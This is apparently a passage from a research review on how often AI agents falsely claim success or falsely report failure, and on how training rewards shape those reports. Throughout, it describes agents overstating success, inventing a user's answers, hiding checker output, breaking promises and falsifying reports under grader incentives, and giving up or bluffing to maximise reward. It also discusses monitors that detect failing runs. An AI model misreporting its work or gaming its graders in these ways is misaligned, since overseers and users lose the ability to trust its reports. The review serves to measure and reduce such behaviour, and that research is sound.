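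Rates also varied widely between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani read its reasoning and found that it tended to consist of reasons an action should have worked, instead of checks on whether it had.

The rate was higher on the phone-app benchmark, where agents falsely claimed success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that ended in an explicit verdict. The models there were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. They overclaimed more on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%).

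### Ordinary coding work

Staged tests may exaggerate or understate what happens when people use agents for their own projects. Three studies have looked at real sessions, and all use the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains coding sessions that developers agreed to log in public repositories. The three studies are therefore not independent, and their shared data includes no private company code.

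In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined these sessions with a larger public collection, for a total of 20,574 sessions. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as claiming that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. Only violations of explicit instructions (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%) were more common.

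The share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but this does not show that agents overclaimed more often. The rate of episodes of all kinds fell over the same period, and complaints about faulty code fell fastest, which raised the share of everything else. Inaccurate self-reporting was also more common in command-line sessions than in code editors (26.7% of episodes compared with 20.4%), and command-line sessions made up more of the later data. Within each type of session, the rise was not statistically significant.

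Tang and colleagues count only what developers objected to, so they miss every overclaim that a developer believed. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second part of their study by taking a random sample of reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and comparing each with the agent's records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained several.

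Their sample of claims that users successfully challenged shows the errors in more detail. The shares below add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories.

| Type of error | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh to see every result, but the page still requested 100. |
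| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean." |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without a test that isolated it. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the previous version. |

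Resolving such an error took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their list of error types to check each claim against the transcript. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in the random sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given only a general request to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's report that installing some packages had created a lock file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the agent had not looked for it afterwards.

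Advani had much less success with language models as judges. None of the five tested could tell false successes from true ones with an AUROC above 0.65, because they tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks. The judges were older models, but they also had to decide whether the task had succeeded, which is harder because a transcript may not show it. FaithDetector only had to decide whether the transcript supported a claim. Its score may also be somewhat inflated, since its developers acknowledge that their annotations could share its errors.

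The research organisation Transluce reported the lowest rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's.

According to the judge's instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent oversells when a reasonable user would come away with too favourable a picture of the work. A case is severe only if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example because untested code went live. In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a planned product, but its question tool returned 16 blank answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them for other agents to follow. Another agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although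 it could not see the page, which was behind a login. The judge would count this as overselling, but not as severe.

### Why the rates differ so much

The 37% from Yang and colleagues and the 1.8% from Zhang both describe SWE-chat sessions, and both can be right because they use different definitions. Yang and colleagues count any claim that goes beyond the records, including honest mistakes. Zhang excludes honest mistakes, minor exaggerations and any case where the evidence of severity is unclear.

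The other differences are largely a matter of denominators. For four of the studies, we can take roughly the same errors and divide by something else:

| Errors counted | Published rate | With another denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 80% of incomplete runs | 55% of all runs |
| False successes in customer service (Advani) | 36% of failed attempts | 6% of all attempts |
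| Unfaithful claims (Yang and colleagues) | 37% of reports | 21% of claims |
| Inaccurate self-reporting (Tang and colleagues) | 23% of episodes | 18 episodes per 100 sessions |

(The 21% is an estimate from FaithDetector's precision and recall on 2,356 claims.)

The rate falls most for Advani because the customer-service agents succeeded in 82% of their attempts and so had few failures to misreport. OverclaimBench agents left two thirds of their reviews incomplete, so the choice of denominator matters less there. If an agent became more capable but no more honest, only its right-hand figure would improve.

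Neither column gives claim precision, but we can again find a ceiling. If every successful customer-service attempt ended with a claim of success, there would be 8,146 true claims and 616 false ones, so 7% of the claims would be false. The share would be higher if some successes went unclaimed. By the rule in the previous section, a delegator should accept these claims unchecked only if accepting a false one is no worse than doing about 14 checks. For claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench, at least 53% of which are false, the limit is about two checks.

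### The missing half of the evidence

None of these studies measures how often agents report failure when their work is sound. In OverclaimBench, the judge never saw the reports from complete runs, so an agent that read every file but said it had skipped some would not be marked wrong. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, no task could succeed as asked, so an agent that reported a problem every time would have scored perfectly.

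The studies of real sessions include plenty of work that agents did well, but the researchers did not look for needless doubt in the agents' reports of it. Yang and colleagues do not separate overly modest claims from overly generous ones. The instructions for Zhang's judge exclude honest hedges from the claims it collects, so an agent could add a dozen useless warnings without affecting the result.

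This also makes the low rates hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 had the lowest false success rate of Advani's eight customer-service models. It may be unusually good at recognising its own failures, or it may just report failure readily. We could tell which only by sorting its closing messages from successful attempts, which Advani did not do.

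## How often agents report failure or doubt when the work is sound

A study can detect underclaims only if some of the agent's attempts succeed, the researchers can confirm this without relying on the agent, and the agent states clearly whether it succeeded. Most honesty tests don't meet all three conditions. Researchers who want to catch false claims usually set tasks that agents will fail, and nobody has independently checked most of the sound work in logged coding sessions.

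Three studies from August and September 2026 suggest that outright underclaims are rare, but only one of them measures the rate directly.

### Two underclaims in 184 successes

The direct measurement comes from CodeActionBench, a robot benchmark by Lyu and colleagues. An agent writes short programs to make a simulated two-armed robot stack bowls, hang a mug on a rack or press a stapler. It receives camera images and feedback on contact and movement, but not the exact positions of objects. When it thinks it has finished or cannot continue, it ends the attempt by writing a report and marking success as true or false. A hidden program then checks what happened in the simulation, and the agent never sees the result.

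Nine configurations, each a model plus the software that runs it, attempted 25 tasks three times. The results for the three strongest, and for all nine together, were:

| | GPT-6 Astra (Codex CLI) | Claude Opus 5 (benchmark's own software) | Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful attempts** | 55 | 37 | 34 | 184 |
| Correctly claimed | 54 | 36 | 30 | 173 |
| Underclaims | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
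| No claim | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| **Failed attempts** | 20 | 38 | 41 | 491 |
| Correctly admitted | 14 | 14 | 12 | 72 |
| Overclaims | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) | 74 (15.1%) |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 | 345 |

The false failure rate across all nine agents was 1.1%. The false success rate was 15%, or 51% if we count only the failed attempts that ended with an explicit claim. Of 74 failure reports, 72 were right, compared with 173 of 247 success claims, so someone delegating work to these agents could trust their failure reports much more than their success reports.

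The missing claims make the first figure less certain. In the three strongest configurations, every missing claim came from an attempt that hit a limit on tool calls or simulated time. An agent that had already completed the task when it hit the limit may not have noticed it was done, or may have been about to report success. Even if all nine missing claims on successful attempts had been underclaims, the false failure rate would be only 6%.

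Two events are also too few to give a precise rate. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 4% if the attempts were independent, but they aren't, because each agent repeated the same tasks in identical scenes. A rate this low is also sensitive to the verifier's criteria. The instructions give the goal but not the exact tolerances, so an agent that reports failure because a mug is slightly crooked would be underclaiming by the verifier's standard, but perhaps not by the mug owner's.

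The results suggest that an agent can avoid overclaims without underclaiming more. Astra had the lowest false success rate of the three strongest configurations and only one underclaim. Excluding attempts with no explicit claim, its sensitivity (*d′*) is about 3.0, compared with 1.9 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. Both claim success readily, with a criterion of about −0.6 for Astra and −0.9 for Opus 5. Astra seems to be better at telling when it has failed, but this is based on only 17 explicit reports about failed attempts.

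These counts leave out over-caveating, because needless warnings in the written report would not change the true-or-false claim.

### Failure declarations on desktop tasks

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents edit documents, browse the web and change settings on an Ubuntu computer. A script checks the computer's final state. The stronger agent uses the model qwen3.7-plus in three stages: a gate decides whether the task is possible, a planner sets milestones and an executor does the work. The weaker agent is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

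| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Success claims | 331 | 214 |
| True success claims | 267 | 96 |
| False success claims | 64 | 118 |
| Claim precision | 81% | 45% |
| Failure declarations | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success on 64 of them, mentioning no obstacle in 61 of those 64. Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability "removed its willingness to report trouble". If so, the weaker agent's 142 declarations should be a good place to look for underclaims.

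The weaker agent solved 113 tasks but correctly claimed success on only 96, leaving 17 solved tasks without a success claim. It made no success claim in 147 runs, and 142 of those were failure declarations if no run counts as both. The other five runs can account for at most five of the 17 solved tasks, so the agent declared failure on between 12 and 17 tasks that the benchmark scored as solved. That would be a false failure rate of 11% to 15% of solved tasks, roughly ten times the rate in the robot benchmark.

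But declaring failure can be the right answer in OSWorld. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, about 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the agent is supposed to say so. Kumar and colleagues count 27 such tasks, so all 17 apparent underclaims could be correct reports that the task was impossible.

The weaker agent may not have made 142 declarations. It hit the limit of 100 steps in 147 runs, the same as the number without a success claim, and 15 of those runs were scored as correct. Many of the "declarations" may therefore be runs that the benchmark cut off. A run that completes the task and then reaches the limit has a missing report, not a false one. The number of real underclaims could be anywhere from zero to 17.

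The stronger agent's count of zero underclaims is also hard to interpret, because its instructions conflicted. One passage told the executor to call a "fail" tool as soon as it thought a task was impossible. A later passage reserved the tool for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and told the executor not to second-guess the gate. On four of the seven impossible tasks that the gate wrongly let through, the executor wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the gate and claimed success. An instruction that suppresses honest admissions of failure would presumably suppress underclaims too, so the zero is little evidence of the model's judgement.

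The gate refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the 334 possible ones, which is a more useful measure. Refusing a possible task would be a false abort. This is not quite an underclaim, because the task would indeed be undone, but the agent would wrongly report it as impossible and the delegator would lose a result that was available. With no false aborts in 334 tasks, the gate's underlying false-abort rate is probably below 1%. However, the gate ran out of turns on 14 tasks and let them through by default, so the design favours attempting a task when in doubt.

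### Runs that end without a claim

An agent that makes fewer success claims can look more honest than it is. For *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 519 tasks on copies of seven websites, including Gmail and Amazon. Each agent tried every task twice, once on the normal site and once on an altered one. The alterations included decoy products, slow responses and messages confirming changes that the server had not made. A person could work around all of them. The researchers used the site's database to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

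The results on the altered sites were:

| Agent | Runs ended with a completion action | Share of those runs that failed | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99–100% | 54% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99–100% | 57% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99–100% | 65% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99–100% | 85% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 65% | 55% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 65% | 58% | 28.1% |

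The two Claude models declared about a third fewer runs finished than the other models did, but their declarations were no more reliable than the Gemini models'. If the Claude models had been good at recognising failure, most of the runs they declared finished should have been sound.

Both Claude models' declarations of completion were somewhat more accurate than they would have been if the models had declared every run finished. For Opus 4.7, 55% of declarations were wrong instead of 68%. This difference need not reflect the model's judgement, because the runs without a completion action include timeouts and loops of repeated clicks, as well as statements that the task was impossible. Both Claude models were slow. Sonnet's median run took 692 seconds, and the time limits ranged from 600 to 1,200 seconds depending on the model. Failing runs often last longer than successful ones, so a time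 limit removes more failures than successes and can improve claim precision by itself.

Agents that worked only from screenshots used a completion action even less often, ending 38% to 51% of their runs with one. Of the runs that ended this way, 65% to 94% had failed.

We estimate from the published shares that Opus 4.7 passed about 164 of the altered tasks, and that about 13 of those runs, or 8%, ended without a completion action. For Sonnet 4.6 it was about 6 of 146, or 4%. Some of these may be underclaims in which the agent called a completed task impossible, and others probably ran out of time. The completion action also doesn't require the agent to claim success, so an agent could finish sound work with a message full of doubt. The study therefore measures how often declared completion is wrong, but not how often agents falsely report failure.

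### How spurious failure reports arise

None of these studies counts underclaims by cause, but they do document situations that could produce them.

Agents can misread tool output as evidence that their work failed. Errors are common in work that succeeds. In the robot benchmark, 15% of Astra's movements did not complete, yet it succeeded in 73% of its attempts. An incomplete movement can also change the scene. Across all nine configurations, simulated time advanced during 2,783 of the 4,045 incomplete movements, so the arm may have moved something before it stopped. An agent that took "incomplete" to mean that nothing had happened could report failure when the bowl was already in place.

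A display can also be out of date. Kumar and colleagues warn their planner that an open application will not show changes that a script makes to its file. An agent that edits a spreadsheet by script and then looks at the open window may conclude that the edit failed. Some of the altered websites also return old data. When a site is slow, an agent may mistake the delay for a failure and repeat the action, which on a shopping site could place a second order. Loops of repeated actions made up 25% of failures on tasks that required patience, a larger share than on any other kind of task, and Yin and colleagues give this mistake as a likely reason.

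In that study, the most common trap involving the server's response was a false confirmation, in which the site reported success but changed nothing. Agents failed 70% of those runs. The catalogue has no trap in which the site makes the change but reports an error. Adding one would test directly for underclaims, and the existing software could probably support it.

An agent that checks its work badly may reject sound work. Kumar and colleagues showed a language model a single screenshot and asked whether the screenshot violated expectations. The answers predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC 0.497). If the stronger agent had used a check like this to reject a fifth of its work, it would have rejected about 58 of its 290 successes and 14 of its 71 failures.

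An agent may report failure because it wrongly believes the task is impossible. The gate's instructions count a task as impossible if it needs a creative workaround, such as an extension that the user did not request. That may be right for OSWorld, but many delegators would be happy with a workaround, and for them the rule would cause false aborts. Whether a task is possible can also depend on how the agent reads the request. XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, notes that downloading an image is possible but downloading one in the image editor GIMP is not, and that some of the original tasks did not make clear which was meant.

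Some Claude users have complained about agents that give up too soon. An agent may stop while a deployment is still finishing and report that it failed, which is an underclaim if the deployment then succeeds. More often, stopping early probably turns a possible success into a real failure. Kumar and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if an automatic monitor halted every run that looked likely to fail. When the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs, the share of tasks solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3%, a loss of about 29 tasks that the agent would have completed.

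Training may add another cause, since a model rewarded for admitting faults might admit to some that it did not commit.

### Doubt during successful work

If an agent reported failure whenever it expressed doubt while working, it could avoid many overclaims but could also report failure on sound work. Kumar and colleagues searched the reasoning of the stronger agent in *CURA* for phrases such as "not working", "try again" and "going in circles". They found at least one in 59 of its 71 failed runs (83%), but also in 131 of its 290 successful ones (45%).

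The monitor does better. It combines these phrases with other signals, such as how much text the agent produces and how the screen changes. The comparison below treats each signal as if it were a failure report:

| Signal | Failed runs caught (of 71) | Successful runs flagged (of 290) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any phrase suggesting difficulty | 59 | 131 | 69% |
| Monitor, loosest setting | 43 | 46 | 52% |
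| Monitor, middle setting | 30 | 19 | 39% |
| Monitor, strictest setting | 20 | 7 | 26% |

Even at the strictest setting, a quarter of the flags are wrong, and the monitor misses most failures. The share of wrong flags is high partly because successful runs outnumber failed ones four to one.

Redoing flagged work is risky. Kumar and colleagues reran the 46 successful runs that the loosest setting had flagged, with a stronger model ready to intervene after an alarm, and 38 succeeded again. Two of the eight failures occurred without intervention, so some of the losses were due to chance. In other runs, the stronger model helped by telling the agent to stop revising work it had already finished.

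An agent whose numerical confidence is too high on average can still doubt much of its sound work. Kaddour and colleagues' overconfident reviewer had an AUROC of 0.58, which means that if we pick one working patch and one broken patch at random, there is a 42% chance that it was more confident in the broken one (counting ties as half).

*CURA* reports a similar measurement for its weaker agent. The agent's weights are open, so Kumar and colleagues could measure its confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The best version of this measure separated true success claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.687. Under the equal-spread assumption of signal detection theory, a threshold that withdrew 80% of the agent's 118 false claims would also withdraw about 56% of its 96 true ones. The share of success claims that were true would rise from 45% to about 64%, but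 the agent would no longer claim success on about 54 tasks it had solved.

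## How rewards set the point at which a model claims success

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, another language model, or a reward model, which is trained to predict which texts human raters prefer. How readily the model claims success depends on how the grader scores true claims, false claims and admissions of failure.

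### Why ordinary training favours overclaiming

Reading an agent's account of its work takes less time than checking the work, so graders often rely on the account. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language-model judge marks. As training went on, the model increasingly asserted that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the required derivation, and the judge could still score these answers highly. To measure the effect, the researchers made the judge quote a supporting passage for each criterion and removed credit if the passage was missing or was only a heading. The study tested written answers, but a judge that sees only an agent's final report has even less to quote from.

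Human raters add a bias against expressed doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave a reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of a reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The replies stopped before naming a city, so the reward model penalised the hedge itself, whether or not doubt was warranted. In the human ratings that the reward model was based on, raters chose both hedged and emphatic texts 9% less often than plain ones.

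Raters therefore like a plain "All tests pass" best, and readers also take it as certain. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. However, the bias in the ratings was small, and the models date from 2023.

On long tasks, one score often covers the whole run. If hidden tests decide that score, the wording of the final report doesn't affect it. Runs that pass usually end with a success claim, so training reinforces the claim along with the work. Runs that fail score zero however candid their reports are, so training does little to reinforce admitting failure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar argument about single answers. If training rewards only correct outcomes and never declining, it selects against declining on every task, including those where the model should decline.

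### A faulty reward or the wrong lesson

Researchers offer two explanations for overclaiming. In specification gaming, developers reward the wrong behaviour and the model learns it. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right on the training tasks, but the model learns a different behaviour that earned the same reward there. The usual example is a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Similarly, an agent trained only on tasks it could complete might learn to end every run by claiming success, because that claim was always true in training.

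If specification gaming causes overclaims, they should cluster in work that the training graders could not check, and better grading of that work should reduce them. If the cause is misgeneralisation, overclaims can also appear in easily checked work once conditions differ from training, for instance when a tool breaks. The remedy would then be to train on tasks where claiming success does not reliably coincide with succeeding.

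In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt mostly favours the first explanation. The post draws on months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long tasks with little supervision. The models oversold their work mainly when it was large or hard to check, and they tended to skip trickier parts when the omission was not obvious. Greenblatt attributes this to poor incentives when models are trained on hard-to-check tasks, but acknowledges in a footnote that faulty generalisation may contribute.

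The models often had the information that their reports left out. One ran a setup script that printed errors, then reported that the machines were ready. When Greenblatt asked later, it answered that the script had failed. Models that had just reported success would typically answer no when asked whether they had completed all their instructions. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes more from a mix of learned habits than from a deliberate plan.

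The post is also relevant to underclaiming. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that its work might be poor. When models admitted failure, they often blamed outside obstacles or called a result impossible when it was probably only difficult. A habit of trying to look successful could produce both errors, because "this cannot be done" makes the agent look better than "I did not manage it". The post describes one person's experience with unusually demanding tasks, so it doesn't show how common either error is.

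In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it thinks graders want. They used an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but needed that tool to finish.

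| Share of runs that broke the promise | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Before reading any documents, the late snapshot already broke its promise about as often as the copy that had learned that completion is rewarded, so it may already have assumed this.

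These examples involve broken promises and falsified logs, not final reports. If the same tendency affects reports, the two explanations are hard to separate. A model that has learned to seek the grader's approval will exploit a faulty reward during training and carry the habit into ungraded work. The 9% figure suggests that such a model can also be very honest when it expects honesty to be rewarded. It might likewise admit too much if it came to believe that graders like admissions.

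### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the grader pays as follows, where *C* is a penalty:

| | Work succeeded | Work failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent claims success** | *R* | −*C* |
| **Agent reports failure** | *U* | *A* |

Let *p* be the agent's own estimate of the chance that its work succeeded. Claiming success earns *pR* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and reporting failure earns *pU* + (1 − *p*)*A*. An agent that maximises its expected reward claims success when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Collecting terms gives *p*(*R* − *U*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*A* + *C*), and so, as long as *R* is larger than *U*,

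*p* ≥ (*A* + *C*) / (*A* + *C* + *R* − *U*).

The point at which the agent claims success depends on only two quantities. The first, *A* + *C*, is what the agent gains by reporting truthfully when the work has failed. The second, *R* − *U*, is what it gains by reporting truthfully when the work is sound. Raising the first or lowering the second makes the agent more cautious.

In the table below, *R* is 1 and the other values vary. The last two columns show the results of applying each threshold to the invented agent introduced at the start, which succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts and has a sensitivity of about 1.95. These results hold if the evidence is equally spread for good and bad work and the agent weighs it perfectly.

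| Grading scheme | *A* | *C* | *U* | Threshold | Overclaims | Underclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only for true success claims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Also rewards warranted admissions and penalises false claims | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 7 | 10 |
| Cannot tell warranted admissions from unwarranted ones | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 16 |
| Same, with a larger penalty for false claims | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 29 |

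In the first scheme, claiming success can never lower the agent's reward, so the agent does best by always claiming it. In the third, the grader rewards the agent for saying "I couldn't get this to work" without checking whether the work was sound. That alone raises the threshold for claiming success from 0.6 to 0.75.

At a threshold of 0.9, an agent that is 80% sure of its work reports failure. Claiming success would earn it 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average, while reporting failure always earns 0.5. If the agent's estimates are calibrated, four in five of these failure reports are wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 removes two or three overclaims per 100 attempts and adds 12 or 13 underclaims.

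A fixed reward trains a model to use the same threshold for every delegator, though delegators need different ones. Under the accept-or-check rule, a threshold of 0.9 suits someone who loses ten times as much by accepting bad work as by checking it. It is far too cautious for someone who loses only twice as much, who would want a threshold of 0.5.

### Paying the agent to give up

The threshold depends only on the sum of *A* and *C*, so a developer could get the same threshold of 0.6 by rewarding admissions (*A* = 0.5, *C* = 1) or by penalising false claims more heavily (*A* = 0, *C* = 1.5). The two schemes have different effects on how hard the agent tries.

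Suppose that an attempt has a chance *q* of succeeding and costs the agent effort *e*, in the same units as the reward. Suppose too that the agent will know whether it has succeeded and will report truthfully. With *R* = 1 and *A* = 0.5, trying earns *q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) − *e*. Giving up at once and admitting failure earns 0.5. Trying therefore pays only if

0.5*q* > *e*.

With no reward for admissions, effort is worth spending when *q* > *e*. For a task with a 30% chance of success, the reward for honesty halves the maximum effort worth spending, from 0.30 to 0.15. Training can penalize effort in practice. Greenblatt suggests that penalties for long outputs, or the risk of a run being cut off, may have trained Opus 4.5 to stop early.

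Neither error rate would reveal the problem, because an agent that quits and reports that the crash remains has told the truth. Its report counts as an honest admission, so more such runs would look like better failure disclosure even though the delegator received less completed work. Rewarding admissions only after a serious attempt would help, but someone would then have to judge how seriously the agent tried.

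Developers sometimes want a model to stop early. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model can stop partway through its reasoning and hand the problem to a fallback, for a fixed reward between 0 and 1. A larger reward makes the model stop more often. In the notation used here, the fixed reward is both *A* and *U*. With no penalty for errors and *R* = 1, the threshold equals the reward, so if the reward for stopping is 0.3, answering is worthwhile only above 30% confidence.

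### Paying for an accurate probability

A grader can avoid choosing a threshold by asking the agent for a probability and leaving the decision to the delegator. The reward then needs to be a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which stating the true probability earns the most on average. The best known is the Brier score. If the agent states a probability *c*, it earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² when the work turns out to be sound and 1 − *c*² when it does not. If the true chance of success is *q*, the average score is

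1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*c* − *q*)².

The agent controls *c* only through the last term, which is smallest when *c* = *q*. Moving away from the truth costs the same in both directions. For work with an 80% chance of being sound:

| Stated chance of success | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 0% | 0.20 |

A flat report of failure, which the harshest scheme above rewarded most, now scores lowest. The score also rewards better checking. An agent that reports "60%" after every attempt, and is right 60% of the time, averages 0.76, while one that checks well enough to report 100% after every success and 0% after every failure averages 1.

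Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention as an Action* that the Brier score has a version of the giving-up problem. A calibrated agent with a 30% chance of success averages 0.79, but if it ruins the work on purpose and states 0%, it scores a perfect 1. Whenever its chance of success is below 50%, an agent can raise its expected score by doing worse and reporting the lower chance. Their remedy is a separate reward for success, worth more than 1. With a bonus of 2, the honest attempt averages 1.39, while the ruined one still scores 1.

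The score also depends on someone finding out whether the work was sound. If a confident report can sway the grader, the agent will learn to predict the grader's verdict, and its confidence will be calibrated to that verdict rather than to whether the work was sound.

### What training does instead

The derivation assumes that a model estimates its chance of success, works out the expected reward for each option and picks the option with the larger one. Training only makes higher-scoring responses more likely, without requiring any of these steps, and the results can be quite different from what the formula predicts. The experiments so far concern answers to questions or verdicts on other people's code, not agents' reports of their own work.

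Training can discard the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong answers, which earn −*C*, and half decline to answer, which earns 0. After the division, the wrong answers count as −1 and the others as +1, whatever the value of *C*.

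He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that this happens in practice, because few groups of responses contain more than two different rewards. They wanted a model that would answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a target stated in the prompt. A model trained with an earlier method that used GRPO declined equally often whatever the target. They removed the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still below the 90% target, but the results show that one model can learn an adjustable threshold. A delegator could perhaps state the stakes of a task in the same way.

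A model may also learn to be cautious in general. Che and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, with a penalty for wrong answers and zero reward for declining. Answering every question lost reward on average. The model stopped answering almost entirely, although it would have earned more reward by answering the easy questions and declining the hard ones. On 500 questions that it could answer, its median chance of attempting one fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

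The hard questions caused the change. When the researchers removed the reward signal from those questions alone, the model kept answering the easy ones. With the signal in place, the model almost stopped answering, which left it almost no rewarded answers from which to recover. A larger model stopped answering just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The average reward could mislead a developer here, since declining every question earns zero, which is better than a negative reward.

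On the same mixture, Che and colleagues also required the model to answer every question and scored a confidence estimate with the Brier score plus a bonus for a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which the model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. They read this confidence from the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether probabilities the model writes out would improve as much.

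The experiment closest to a success report comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*. They showed two small models short programs, half of which had a bug. A verdict of "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even when the program had a bug, because the grader did not check it. A verdict of "buggy" earned a different reward, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed.

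The simple prediction is that a model will bluff when trying to expose the bug earns less reward on average than bluffing. When attempts earned 0.95 times as much as bluffing, both models ended up calling almost every buggy program correct. When attempts earned twice as much, the models exposed most bugs and still called 79% and 78% of the correct programs correct, about as many as before training. When attempts earned three times as much, the models flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, but also about half of the correct ones. Flagging correct programs was the closest that any of these experiments came to producing underclaiming. Each condition had only one run per model.

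A reward-maximiser would also raise some of those false alarms. If the reward for exposing a bug is three times the reward for the safe verdict, a model should say "buggy" whenever it thinks a bug is at least one-third likely. But the models also seem to have shifted their verdicts as a whole. In a parallel experiment with logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov found that an early training step on one puzzle moved the verdicts on nearly all the others by about the same amount. Models that had learned to bluff on these puzzles still distinguished the two kinds internally, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. In signal-detection terms, the reward had moved the criterion and left most of the sensitivity intact.

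The average reward does not determine whether a model ends up bluffing either. On the logic puzzles, the researchers compared a reward that checked the model's evidence with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start. Under both, honest attempts initially earned slightly less than bluffing. All four models with the checked reward moved towards bluffing, then recovered as their evidence improved enough for honesty to earn more. All four with the lottery, which did not give more reward for better evidence, ended up bluffing.

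In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained one of the code models on buggy programs alone. After ten steps it flagged 92% of them. By step 30 it no longer called any correct programs correct, though it had called 80% of them correct before training. A developer who trained an agent only on tasks that cannot succeed, like those in Guo and colleagues' tests, would risk the same result.

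## Training a model to admit failure in a separate answer

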